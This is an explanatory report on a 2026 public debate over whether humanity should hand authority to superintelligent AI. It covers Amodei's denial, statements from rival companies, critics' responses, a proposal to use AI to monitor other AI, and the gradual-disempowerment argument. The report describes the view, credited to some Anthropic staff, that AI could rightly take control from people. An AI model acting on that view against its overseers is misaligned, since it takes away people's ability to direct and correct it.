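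In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. On this view, if AI proves clearly better than people at treating illness and averting disasters, insisting on human control would be unreasonable and perhaps wrong. Supporters compare handing over authority to letting cars drive themselves once they are safer than human drivers.

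*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who says that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose the direction for itself and humanity. Teslo objects that people would become well-kept inhabitants of a civilization they no longer directed. He also asks when most of humanity would have consented to this.

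Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared government by AI to autocracy, which he said greater efficiency would not justify. But he distinguishes this from letting AI do particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, which could save lives in many cases. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei would consider limits on AI that builds its successors too autonomously, and on uses that destroy jobs faster than people can adapt.

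Rival companies also said they wanted people to stay in control. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman argued that AI should "maximize human empowerment". They gave this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence exceeds human ability. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

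Critics questioned Amodei's denial because of his earlier remarks. In February he had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his November post did not address such remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that Amodei supports a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), however, in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

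The February remark fits the distinction between tasks and government if it refers to tasks such as driving. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described an arrangement that is harder to classify, in which AI systems would distribute economic resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in people, perhaps using standards derived from human values. Deciding who receives what is a large part of governing. But Amodei presented this as one possibility, and has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they decide less well than AI.

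Mowshowitz's main objection to all the companies is that they reject a handover but have no workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent AI. He thinks every alternative to a handover that he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. Boaz Barak wants people to use AI to monitor other AI and keep well-behaved systems ahead of dangerous ones. Mowshowitz replies that even this would need a cap on the pace of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

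According to the argument about gradual disempowerment, people could also lose control without anyone deciding to hand it over. A hospital, a bank and a ministry might each have good reasons to automate one more task, until nobody could check how the whole system worked. Institutions could guard against this by making people practice without AI, but results would be worse during that practice. In the colonoscopy example, suppose practice kept doctors' unassisted detection rate at 28.4%, while AI raised it to 34.4%. If doctors did one procedure in ten without AI, they would miss adenomas in about six more patients per thousand than if they always used it. Those patients would all be among the tenth examined without AI, and nobody knows whether one procedure in ten would be enough practice.
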